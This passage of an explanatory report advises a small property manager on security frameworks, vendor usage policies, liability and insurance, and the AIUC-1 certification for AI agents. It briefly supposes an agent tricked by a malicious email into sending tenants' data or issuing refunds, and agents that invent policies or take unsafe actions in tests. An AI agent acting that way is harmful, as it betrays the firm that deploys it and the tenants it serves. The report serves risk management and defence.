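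The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, goes further than OWASP in choosing measures for small organizations. Version 8.1 of its Critical Security Controls contains 153 measures, called safeguards, under 18 headings. CIS sorts them into three *implementation groups* by an organization's resources and risks. Implementation Group 1, or IG1, has 56 safeguards and is for organizations with little IT or security expertise. Group 2 adds 74, and Group 3 adds the remaining 23.

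The IG1 safeguards cover ordinary computer security, but many also protect a firm's AI systems. The examples on the right apply the safeguards to the property manager and do not come from CIS.

| IG1 safeguard | What it could mean for the property manager's AI |
|---|---|
| List software and deal with unauthorized programs (2.1, 2.3) | List the three AI products, and either approve or block any other chatbot that employees use |
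| Limit access to data by need (3.3) | Let the agent open repair requests but not the flat owners' bank statements |
| Revoke access promptly (6.2) | Close a former employee's chatbot account |
| Require multi-factor authentication for administrators (6.5) | Protect the account that can change the refund cap |
| Collect logs (8.2) | Record the agent's emails, bookings and refunds |
| Back up data automatically (11.2) | Be able to restore a calendar that the agent has wiped |
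| Train staff to handle data (14.4) | Teach employees what they may not paste into a chatbot |
| List service providers (15.1) | Include the chatbot's vendor |
| Name a person to manage incidents, and a backup (17.1) | Have someone who can deal with the agent when the office manager is on holiday |

The safeguard on administrators' accounts is easy to underrate, but it also protects the limits on the agent. If an attacker steals the office manager's password and can log in as her, he can raise the refund cap to any amount and then email the agent.

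IG1 also leaves out some measures that an agent needs. It requires a firm to collect logs, but regular log reviews and tests of whether backups work begin only in Group 2. As with the British code, the property manager could therefore comply without ever reading the logs. None of IG1's 56 safeguards requires a limit on payments or a check of the chatbot's answers. IG1 sensibly leaves out penetration testing, which requires specialists and costs too much for most small deployers.

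The owner of the property management firm still has to decide which CIS Implementation Group it belongs to. Its limited resources clearly place it in IG1, but IG1 is meant mainly for organizations whose data is not very sensitive. Organizations that hold sensitive client information often belong in IG2, and the firm has copies of tenants' passports and bank details. However, nobody on its staff could carry out the 74 safeguards that IG2 adds. The sensible course is to start with IG1 and add the few safeguards from the higher groups that matter most for an AI agent, above all the review of its logs.

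CIS wrote the Controls before generative AI became common in offices. In April 2026, it published the *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide*, which reinterprets them for systems that read and generate text. CIS also offers companion guides for AI agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect models to tools and data.

The first of these guides covers risks that ordinary security measures handle badly, including prompt injection, tools with too many permissions and models that the provider updates without the customer's involvement. CIS asks organizations to control changes to prompts and guardrails, which are the instructions and filters that shape what a model does. At the property management firm, this could be a rule that only the office manager edits the chatbot's instructions and that she keeps the old version. CIS also wants organizations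 to be able to contain an AI system quickly when it behaves unexpectedly. A small firm would need at least an off switch that more than one employee knows how to use.

Much of the rest is for larger organizations, since the guide covers AI systems from training to retirement. An owner who already has an IT contractor could ask them to carry out IG1 and pick out the parts of the AI guides that apply to her three products. The contractor may well know the Controls already, though few office managers will.

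### Harms without an attacker and the work of choosing

These documents focus on security, so a firm could follow all of them and still treat people badly, as with the British code. The main exception is misinformation, but OWASP's advice on it is mostly for developers, such as making a system verify a claim before it acts. None of the ten risks covers a secure tool that ranks rental applicants unfairly, or a chatbot that replies cheerfully to a tenant in despair.

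The incident data has a similar gap. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* leaves out cases of bias unless they also involve a security failure. If other collections do the same, unfair decisions will look rarer than they are in any ranking that uses them.

OWASP also has a broader document, the *AI Testing Guide*, which includes fairness, reliability and privacy according to Respan, but it is one more thing for the owner to read. Her agent is part of an application and also acts on its own, so it falls under both the LLM list and the agentic list, and OWASP advises organizations in this position to use both. In September OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard, a directory of security products and a guide that connects its advice to other frameworks. The new Top 10 alone has an appendix that maps its risks to nine frameworks.

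Each of these free documents may help a security team. A firm without one has to pay someone to choose among them or spend its own time choosing, and may give up before it reaches the refund cap. As with security tests, it makes more sense for a vendor to check its chatbot against the AISVS once for all its customers. The office manager would then need only the result and a short list of the settings she still has to manage.

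## What model vendors require and what they leave to the customer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google attach usage policies to their models, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. For a firm whose tenants all live in Britain, these policies may be the only binding rules written specifically for AI. The owner of the property management company may never have dealt with any of those companies, because she bought her chatbot from a software company that builds on one of their models. If the model is Anthropic's, its policy still covers her, because it applies to anyone who sends text to Anthropic's models, including through resellers and other companies' products. She should ask the vendor whose model the chatbot uses.

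OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic announced its current policy on 8 October, in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and the policy took effect on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is dated 17 December 2024. The main business contracts are separate documents. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such terms, OpenAI's current services agreement is dated 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's commercial terms are dated 17 June 2025.

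### Disclosure, human review and minors

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the clearest rule on disclosure. Customers must tell outsiders who communicate directly with their chatbot or agent that they are dealing with an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. The rule covers the property manager's agent when it emails a tenant, and it applies in both London and Dublin. OpenAI's usage policies do not require disclosure in general, though they ban deceit and impersonation. Google bans claiming, with intent to deceive, that generated content was created solely by a human. A chatbot called "Emma" with no disclosure that it is an AI would break Anthropic's rule, but might not break OpenAI's or Google's.

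All three companies require human involvement in important decisions about people, and all three list housing as an area where this applies. OpenAI bans automating "high-stakes actions" without human review, and Google bans automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights unless a human supervises them. Anthropic requires a qualified person with the authority to change the result to review the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it. It also requires the customer to tell the person affected that it used AI.

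Anthropic specifically lists ranking rental applications. The office manager who opened only the ten highest-scoring of 40 applications would break its rule, because nobody reviewed the other 30. She would probably break OpenAI's rule too, but under Google's vaguer wording she could argue that choosing a tenant from the ten was supervision. The EU AI Act might not treat the same ranking as high-risk, so a contract can require more than the law does. Contracts also change faster than the law. Anthropic's 2025 update limited these requirements to outputs that consumers see, but its 2026 policy has no such limit.

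Anthropic's high-risk areas also include advising individuals on their legal rights and obligations, which can include answering ordinary questions. Suppose a tenant asks the chatbot how much notice she has to give. A general explanation of the rules is exempt. But if the chatbot searches her lease and replies that she must give two months' notice, it is probably advising her on her obligations, and a qualified person would have to check the reply before she sees it. A live chatbot can't wait for that check, so the firm should have it explain the general rule and pass questions about a particular lease to an employee. OpenAI's closest rule covers only tailored advice that requires a licence, so it may not apply to notice periods.

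The rules on minors are hard to apply to a public website. Anthropic requires products that serve minors to follow extra guidelines, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's or guardian's consent. The property manager can't tell whether the person reporting a leak is 15, and it would be unreasonable to demand identity documents from everyone who reports one. A school or youth charity, however, should settle with the vendor whether and on what terms minors may use the product before buying it.

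### Testing, reporting and tenants' data

None of the three usage policies requires an ordinary business to test its chatbot before launch. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for evaluating whether outputs suit its purpose, and OpenAI has a similar clause. Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services was stricter in 2025, requiring customers to test the applications they built, keep meaningful human oversight and give users a way to report problems.

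OpenAI and Google also publish safety guides for developers, which recommend measures such as trying to trick the system before launch. These guides are mostly advice, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers who connect to its models directly to follow the applicable documentation, which may include its safety guide.

Some vendors restrict how a firm may test its system. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic bans unauthorized attempts to make its models produce harmful outputs, but it lets customers run security tests on systems they own or operate. An office manager can probably email her own agent a fake refund request, since this tests her firm's refund process. She should get the vendor's written permission before hiring someone to attack the model itself.

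OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to report a compromised account promptly. Their main contracts don't require a report when an agent pays the wrong person or a chatbot misinforms a tenant. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate or harmful outputs but doesn't require it, so the company may never learn about most of these outputs.

Anthropic's business terms bar it from training models on customers' content, and OpenAI's require the customer's explicit agreement before it uses such content to improve its services. These terms don't cover an employee's personal account. Free access can also come with worse terms. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini models let it improve its products using content that developers outside Europe submitted through the free service, but not content they submitted through the paid one.

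The vendors' terms on retention are less clear. When a contract ends, OpenAI promises to delete the customer's content within 30 days, with exceptions such as legal duties, and Anthropic promises to destroy it on request, except for backups and legally required copies. Neither promise sets how long the vendor keeps a tenant's message on its servers while the account is active, so the office manager should ask for that period in writing.

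### Who pays for a wrong answer

OpenAI and Anthropic both cap what a customer can recover at the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. If the property manager pays $50 a month for direct access to a model and its agent causes the $40,000 loss from the earlier example, it could normally claim at most 12 × $50 = $600, or 1.5% of the loss. Both companies also generally exclude lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 terms lifted the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but not for an ordinary wrong answer.

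An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the cost of legal claims against someone else. Both companies offer customers one for intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's suit over copied text, but not for a claim by a tenant who relied on a false notice period.

OpenAI's copyright protection has gaps that affect small firms. The company promises to cover copyright claims about a model's output for customers who use its API and those on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, the plan a firm of 12 would be most likely to buy. A customer can also lose the protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

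In return, customers agree to cover some claims against the vendor. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, a customer that built its own application had to cover third parties' claims related to it, and the 12-month cap did not apply to this duty. If the firm had a freelancer build its chatbot and a tenant sued OpenAI over a wrong answer, the firm could have to pay OpenAI's costs. Anthropic's requirement is narrower, but it covers claims that arise from breaking its usage policy. The firm could therefore also have to pay if a rejected applicant sued Anthropic over a ranking that no one had reviewed.

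Anthropic also requires customers to warn their users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. The property manager has to display this warning if it contracts directly with Anthropic, but the Air Canada decision suggests that a warning may not protect the firm much.

### The division of labour

The table shows how the tasks divide when a small firm uses a model that someone else hosts.

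| Task | Who handles it | What this means for the property manager |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model and building in refusals | Vendor | The firm can't change the training, and it gets no guarantee that answers are accurate |
| Monitoring for abuse | Vendor | The vendor looks for misuse such as fraud and malware, not for wrong notice periods |
| Securing the vendor's servers | Vendor | A direct customer of OpenAI can request its latest security audit reports once a year |
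| Permissions and spending limits | Customer | The office manager decides which folders the agent can open and how much it can refund |
| Documents the chatbot searches | Customer | She has to replace the old repairs policy when it changes |
| Who sees answers, and who checks them first | Customer | She decides which questions go to an employee |
| Malicious instructions in incoming email | Neither clearly | The vendor trains the model to resist them, but the firm answers for the refund if that fails |
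| A model update that changes answers | Neither clearly | The firm may learn of the change from a tenant |

OpenAI leaves nearly everything about agents to the customer. The customer is responsible for an agent's actions and payments, and must set "appropriate limits", review what the agent does and monitor its accounts. OpenAI doesn't specify what limits are appropriate. Anthropic's rule for machinery is much more precise. If a model controls equipment that could injure someone, such as a heavy gate, the equipment or a separate controller must enforce the safe limits, whatever the model generates. A refund cap in the payment software follows the same principle, but Anthropic has no such rule for money.

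The most awkward gap is notice of model updates. OpenAI has to notify customers only when an update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must still give 30 days' notice. If an update made the firm's chatbot confidently answer questions about deposits that it used to pass to an employee, OpenAI would owe the firm no notice, because the service could still do everything it did before. In its commercial terms, Anthropic promises 30 days' notice of most new terms, but not of changes in a model's behaviour.

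Developers who connect directly to a model can often choose a dated version that stays the same until the vendor retires it. A firm that uses a ready-made chatbot depends on the chatbot's vendor to choose such a version and to tell the firm when it changes. The owner can ask for both commitments in the contract, although a customer with 12 employees may not get them. If she doesn't, she can protect the firm by testing the chatbot again herself.

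### When the firm runs the model itself

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone can download and run it. If the property manager installs such a model on an office computer, the firm takes over much of the work that the table assigns to the vendor. It has to secure the computer, update the software that runs the model, keep logs, add filters and watch for abuse. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but further training can weaken or remove these refusals, and people share versions altered in this way.

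Usage rules can still apply to models that customers download. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers its downloadable health models and any models derived from them, so a clinic remains bound by the policy after a contractor adapts one. But Google can't scan prompts that never leave the clinic's computer.

How much this matters depends on who runs the model and what it does. If the chatbot's vendor hosts an open-weight model on its own servers, the vendor is responsible for the extra tasks, and the firm only has to ask who does the filtering and monitoring. If a freelancer installs the model in the office and then leaves, probably nobody will do these tasks. That may be acceptable for a staff assistant that only drafts letters, where tenants' data never leaves the building, but it is a poor arrangement for an agent that reads strangers' email.

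Self-hosting solves the update problem, because the model stays the same until the firm replaces it. A refugee charity with very sensitive case files could reasonably decide that privacy and stability are worth a contractor's monthly fee, but most small firms would do better with a hosted model on business terms.

### Do vendors enforce their rules?

OpenAI used to review applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar approach. Software scans use of the Gemini models for content such as harassment and dangerous material, and Google adds manual checks when a project looks consistently suspicious.

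This kind of monitoring can catch someone who asks for malware, but it is badly suited to enforcing the rules that matter most to a small deployer. The vendor receives the conversation's text but doesn't see whether the website tells tenants they are talking to an AI, or whether the office manager opened an application before rejecting it.

Vendors have acted against small companies, at least after bad publicity. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, after press reports about the chatbot. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toy maker, after the US consumer group PIRG found that the company's talking teddy bear discussed sexual topics and where to find knives. Outsiders could easily see the conduct in both cases, so they are weak evidence that a vendor would notice a property manager that fails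 to disclose its use of AI. The usage policies contain no figures on how often vendors detect such failures.

### How far an owner can rely on vendor checklists

Vendors know their products better than any regulator, and their terms reach customers who have never heard of OWASP or the British code. Vendors can also build a rule into the product. If a chatbot displays "You are talking to an AI" by default, an owner who never reads the policy will still comply unless someone removes the notice.

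Vendors' written terms deserve limited trust because lawyers draft them partly to protect the vendor. A warning to check every answer shifts blame for errors to the customer without making the answers more accurate. Terms also differ between vendors, so a firm that switches to a chatbot built on another vendor's model could lose its duty to disclose without noticing.

Vendors give advance notice of some rule changes, but customers may miss others. Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of its latest usage policy, and OpenAI gave 30. OpenAI also updated its service terms in June, September and November 2026, according to its own page and ConductAtlas (2026), and few office managers will check for such updates. A firm that buys through another company may never receive a notice.

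Anthropic's requirements to disclose the use of AI and to have a qualified person review important decisions are specific enough for the owner to adopt whichever model she uses, and she can ask any vendor to make them defaults. But accepting a vendor's terms doesn't prove that her system is safe, because an agent with no cap on refunds could run for years without anyone at the vendor objecting.

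## What insurers exclude, cover and ask for

With the vendor's liability capped at $600, the property manager would bear $39,400 of a $40,000 loss, and most small firms would turn to their insurer for that money. Until recently, standard business policies didn't mention AI. Insurers paid for losses that involved it because nothing in the policy ruled them out, which lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This is changing quickly in the United States, where insurers have been able since January 2026 to add standard AI *exclusions*, clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy.

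### Which policy used to cover which failure

A small firm usually has up to three policies that matter here. *General liability* insurance has two main parts. Coverage A pays when the firm injures someone or damages their property, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copying someone's slogan in an advert. *Professional liability* insurance, also called errors and omissions, pays when a mistake in the firm's services costs someone money. *Cyber* insurance pays for data breaches and attacks on the firm's systems.

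Many small American firms buy a package called a businessowners policy and assume that it includes cyber cover. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, written for the Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, warns that the cyber cover is minimal.

| Kind of failure | Policy most likely to pay under the old wording |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer that someone relies on | Professional liability if it costs them money, general liability if it injures them |
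| An employee enters personal data into a chatbot | Cyber |
| Prompt injection | Cyber, though cover for stolen money varies a lot |
| An agent's own mistake | Professional liability for an unnecessary boiler, general liability for a flooded flat |
| Harm to a vulnerable user | General liability, if it counts as bodily injury |

*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, points out that the kind of claim matters more than the technology behind it. If the chatbot gives bad advice about a gas smell and the tenant ends up in hospital, the claim falls under general liability, but if the same advice only makes her pay for an unnecessary engineer's visit, it falls under professional liability. To be covered when a rejected job applicant alleges discrimination, the firm would need a fourth policy, employment practices liability.

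### What the standard exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers build on. It has written three exclusions for *generative AI*, which it defines as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses (Big “I”, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). All three of the property manager's systems clearly fall within this definition.

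| Form | What it removes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy part for products and completed work |

The third form, completed-work cover, matters more to a plumber or builder than to the property manager. It pays when, for example, a pipe bursts a month after the plumber fitted it.

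For the property manager, the most serious effect of CG 40 47 is the loss of bodily injury cover. The worst thing its chatbot could plausibly produce is a wrong answer about a gas leak, and a claim for a tenant's death or lasting injury could easily exceed everything the firm owns. If the insurer insists on an exclusion, the owner should therefore ask for CG 40 48, which leaves bodily injury cover in place. She needs that cover more than cover for adverts, because her staff can check an advert before it goes out, while nobody checks the chatbot's answers at midnight.

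Insurers don't have to use any of these forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal (2026) that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse to insure a risky customer at all. Insurers also have little loss history to price from, and Lyons notes that a single AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Premiums based on occasional staff errors may be too low to cover a chatbot that gives every tenant the same wrong answer.

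The words "arising out of" will probably cause the most disputes. Suppose an employee writes a letter that contains a wrong safety instruction, has the staff assistant correct the grammar, and someone is injured by following it. The insurer could say the injury arose out of generative AI, and the firm could reply that the mistake was the employee's. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also interpret exclusions narrowly and in the customer's favour, as the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* points out. As of July, no court had given a leading decision on the new exclusions.

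### Exclusions for any use of AI

Some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions. One, quoted in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026), excludes any claim "in any way involving" the firm's use of generative AI, even if that use is only alleged. Under this wording, the firm could lose its cover for a tenant's claim just because the tenant's lawyer alleged that a chatbot wrote the letter.

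The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect company directors. It applies to anyone's use of AI, whether or not they work for the firm. Its definition of AI closely follows the EU AI Act's and includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations, so an ordinary tenant-scoring tool would count.

*The AI Coverage Gap*, by Lathrop GPM, a law firm that represents policyholders, lists what exclusions of this kind can remove from cover, including claims over chatbot statements, inadequate AI training or controls, and failure to spot AI-generated content from outsiders. If a property manager accepted a rental applicant's forged employer's reference, written by a chatbot, the flat's owner might sue for the unpaid rent. The property manager could lose its cover for that claim even if it had never used AI.

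This is a bigger problem than the ISO forms for most small deployers, because their most likely AI failure is a wrong answer that costs somebody money, and professional liability is the policy that would pay for it. An owner who checks only her general liability policy could easily miss the most important clause.

### How common the exclusions are

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators, so the filings give a rough idea of how widely they have adopted generative AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, in the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of them were already in force and 3,955 applied to types of policy that contractors and small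 businesses commonly buy. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April.

The filings don't fully support that headline, because each record counts a filed form rather than a policy that uses it. An insurer that filed the same form in all 50 jurisdictions for four kinds of policy would produce 200 records, even if it hadn't yet added the exclusion to any customer's contract. Big “I” explains that insurers often file forms to have them ready, then use them only for riskier customers. In July, Lam didn't know how many insurers had adopted the ISO exclusions.

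Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' filings, found that regulators had approved over 41% of the AI exclusions in filings from 1 January to 21 April 2026 and rejected less than 1%. The rest were presumably still pending. Regulators' reasons for objecting included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI. About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of the main policy. A firm whose main policy has no AI exclusion can therefore still lack cover for the part of a large claim above that limit.

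Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells risk evidence to insurers, says many firms have lost AI cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for small firms, since few owners read a renewal line by line. The broker Gallagher recommends looking for the form number, CG 40 47 01 26, or similar language (*What construction companies should know*). The property manager's owner can ask her broker in writing whether any of her policies has an AI exclusion and how it is worded.

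Dubose and Van Houten stress that policy terms are negotiable, but add that the result depends partly on how much the customer matters to the insurer. A firm of 12 has little leverage. A modest request, such as an exception for incidental use or for bodily injury, has a better chance, and Jones Day suggests both. She could also ask her broker for quotes from other insurers, since some may charge for the risk instead of excluding it.

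### Three claims against the property manager

#### An advert with someone else's slogan

An employee asks the staff assistant to write an advert, and it produces a slogan that a rival letting agency has used for years. The rival sues. Under the old wording, the firm's general liability insurer would probably pay for the lawyer and the settlement, because Coverage B includes infringing a slogan in an advert. With CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 attached, the insurer could refuse to pay for either. The lawyer may well cost more than the settlement, so losing the insurer's defence could be expensive even if the rival's case is weak.

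#### A wrong answer about notice

The tenant whom the chatbot told to give one month's notice instead of two might owe $1,500 in extra rent because of the mistake. General liability would not cover this, even without an AI exclusion, because nobody suffered an injury, property damage or anything on the Coverage B list. Professional liability might pay if the policy treats answering tenants as part of the firm's services and has no broad AI exclusion.

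The firm would probably pay this tenant itself. Professional policies usually have a *deductible*, the amount a customer pays before the insurer pays anything, and it could easily exceed $1,500. Insurance becomes important if the chatbot repeats the mistake. If 60 tenants each lose $1,500, their losses total $90,000. The owner should ask whether the insurer would treat their claims as one event with one deductible or as 60 separate ones. With a $2,500 deductible, the firm would pay $2,500 if the claims counted as one event, but the entire $90,000 if they counted separately, because each claim would be smaller than the deductible.

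#### Tenants' data in the wrong inbox

A plumber asks for a tenant's phone number, and the agent replies with a spreadsheet of 300 tenants that includes their bank details. Of the firm's insurance policies, the cyber policy is the most likely to pay for legal advice and for notifying the tenants. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks at present, because many insurers treat them as ordinary data breaches. But some policies are clearer about break-ins than about a firm's own mistakes. Nobody broke in, and the agent had permission to use both the mailbox and the spreadsheet, so the policy must also cover accidental disclosure.

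If a malicious email had tricked the agent into sending the spreadsheet, the firm could more easily call the incident an attack. Stolen money may not be covered, because some policies pay for fraudulent transfers only if a criminal deceived an employee, and an agent is not an employee. Before the agent issues its first refund, the owner should get the insurer to say in writing whether the policy covers transfers made by a deceived agent.

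### Cover written for AI

HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the same losses that CG 40 47 excludes. *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* (Musselwhite, 2026) gives the example of an appliance shop whose employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher. The instructions cause a leak, and the customer claims for water damage.

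HSB provides the cover through partner insurers, which add it to their own business policies once regulators approve it. The property manager can get it only if its insurer is a partner.

HSB's cover would probably pay for the slogan claim and for a tenant injured after bad advice about gas. It seems to leave out the notice claim, because HSB lists no cover for claims by people who only lost money. The spreadsheet claim is less clear, because HSB covers lawsuits over privacy violations and so might pay if a tenant sued, but its description doesn't mention the cost of notifying the other 299 tenants. A firm that bought this cover to fill the gap left by CG 40 47 could still be uninsured for its most likely AI failure.

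Testudo, a specialist that sells through the Lloyd's insurance market in London, designed a policy that covers more of these losses. According to Big “I”, it covers financial loss caused by AI errors and the accidental disclosure of protected data, and is meant for businesses that use AI bought from vendors. Testudo planned to turn away developers that customize a model to create a specific system. A firm that had a freelancer build its chatbot should therefore ask whether Testudo would count it as such a developer, much as it has to ask whether it is a provider under EU law.

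In November 2026 the cyber insurer Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, describes it as cover for situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out. The property manager's agent is an obvious candidate for this cover. Before buying, the owner should describe the three claims above to the broker and ask which of them the policy would pay for, because it is hard to tell from a policy's name.

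### What insurers ask about AI controls

Insurers have begun to ask about AI in their application and renewal forms. Lathrop GPM expects closer scrutiny from 2026 and advises firms to have written rules for AI, with human oversight and approval. Fenwick warns that insurers can use application questions to narrow cover even when the policy has no visible AI exclusion.

The property manager can prepare for most of this with one page that lists the three systems, what each can access, the refund limits, who approves larger payments, who reads the logs, and who can switch the agent off. The office manager would already have much of this information if she had made the list of tools that the British code requires.

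The answers have to be accurate. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said on its application that it protected its servers with multi-factor authentication, when it used it only for its firewall. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy, so the company lost its cover for the attack. If the property manager's owner writes that "a person approves every refund" when the agent issues refunds under $50 on its own, she also risks losing her cover.

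Good records could later help an organization get cover for AI losses. Insuraviews predicts that some insurers will exclude all AI losses, while others will restore cover for AI use that a customer has disclosed and can document. Some specialists ask for less. Testudo, for instance, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits".

Questions written for ordinary cyber insurance may also miss the controls that matter for AI. Kenneally says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure supports the case for her company's product and depends on what counts as an incident, but the general point is sound, since multi-factor authentication doesn't stop a chatbot from misquoting a lease. An insurer that wants to know how much the property manager's agent could lose in a night should ask about its daily refund limit.

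### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with much more demanding checks. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC revises it every quarter. Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tests, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents.

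A company that wants a certificate first compares its agent with the standard and fixes any gaps. An accredited auditor then collects evidence and writes a report; Schellman was the first auditor to be accredited. AIUC itself attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios drawn from real incidents to see whether the agent leaks data, invents policies or takes unsafe actions. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a vendor of customer service chatbots. The certificate lasts 12 months, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

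The company can then buy insurance against its agent's failures, at a price that depends on the audit. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that makes up a policy. The tests also help insurers because they lack loss history. If an agent invents a refund policy in 3 of 1,000 trials, an underwriter has at least some basis for a price, although a test can't predict how often real customers will ask about refunds.

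AIUC's founders compare this to the early history of fire insurance. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped set up a fire insurance company in Philadelphia, which they credit with early building rules and inspections. They make a similar argument about Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products. They argue that in both cases insurers had a reason to prevent fires because they paid for the damage.

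### Can one company write the standard and sell the cover?

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid those agencies to rate their bonds and could go elsewhere if they didn't like the rating, so the agencies had a reason to be generous. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and that the vendor chooses both its auditor and which agent to certify.

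AIUC's founders responded to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in the company. Chief executive Rune Kvist said that rating agencies had no money at stake when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC has "skin in the game" through its insurance. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that partner insurers pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so it earns much less or nothing if certified agents cause large losses. Kvist added that insurers would then stop working with AIUC.

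This is a real incentive, but AIUC doesn't bear losses as an insurer does. Mindgard notes that a partner insurer issues the policy and pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission. In an invented example, a vendor pays $50,000 for certification and $40,000 for insurance, and AIUC's commission on the policy is at most $8,000. If the agent causes a $1 million claim, the insurer pays it, and AIUC loses its commission but keeps the $50,000. The certification fee could therefore matter more to AIUC than a single bad policy, although losing an insurer's trust could cost it far more in the long run.

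The founders' reply is weakest for companies that buy a certificate but no insurance, which AIUC allows. If one of these companies' agents caused harm, AIUC's commission wouldn't fall, so only its reputation would suffer. The insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to prevent harms that its policies don't cover. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many certified agents it insures, how many companies fail certification, and how often certified agents later lead to claims.

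### A certificate for the vendor

Some descriptions of AIUC-1 make it sound suitable for the property manager. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends it to organizations whose agents deal with customers or have access to confidential data, and the property manager's agent does both. Dattani says AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they started, although it needed far more help than a large company.

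Certification is too expensive for a small organization. When the podcast's host guessed that it costs five or six figures, Kvist said that was broadly correct. Even $10,000 would be five times the agent's expected loss of $2,000 a year in the earlier example, so by Hand's formula the firm wouldn't owe its tenants certification even if it removed all the risk. Mindgard also says AIUC-1 is realistically for large businesses at present and would be a heavy burden for anyone without a security team.

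Vendors that sell to small firms can spread the cost of certification across their customers. A vendor that spends $100,000 and has 5,000 customers pays $20 per customer.

A small buyer should treat a vendor's certificate as useful evidence, but ask which agent, tools and model version the audit covered, because the vendor may have certified one product and be selling another. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. An office manager may not understand all of the results, but a vendor's refusal to share even a summary is a reason to consider other vendors.

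Even a well-tested product can fail when a firm uses it. An ordinary product certificate doesn't cover whether the property manager has replaced its old repairs policy, removed the agent's access to bank statements or set a daily limit on refunds. AIUC is experimenting with certificates for individual deployments, testing an agent with one customer's own policies, but the example Kvist gave of such a customer was a bank.

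## A minimum set of controls, step by step

No law, code, security list, vendor contract or insurance policy gives the owner of the property management company a short list she could adopt as is. The ten controls below combine material from those sources with recent research on agents, so they have no official standing. Controls 1 to 4 apply to every use, including a staff assistant. A customer chatbot needs controls 1 to 7, and an agent needs all ten.

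Each control passes the five tests for a minimum, although some pass only narrowly, usually because the check is weak.

### Updates and backups come first

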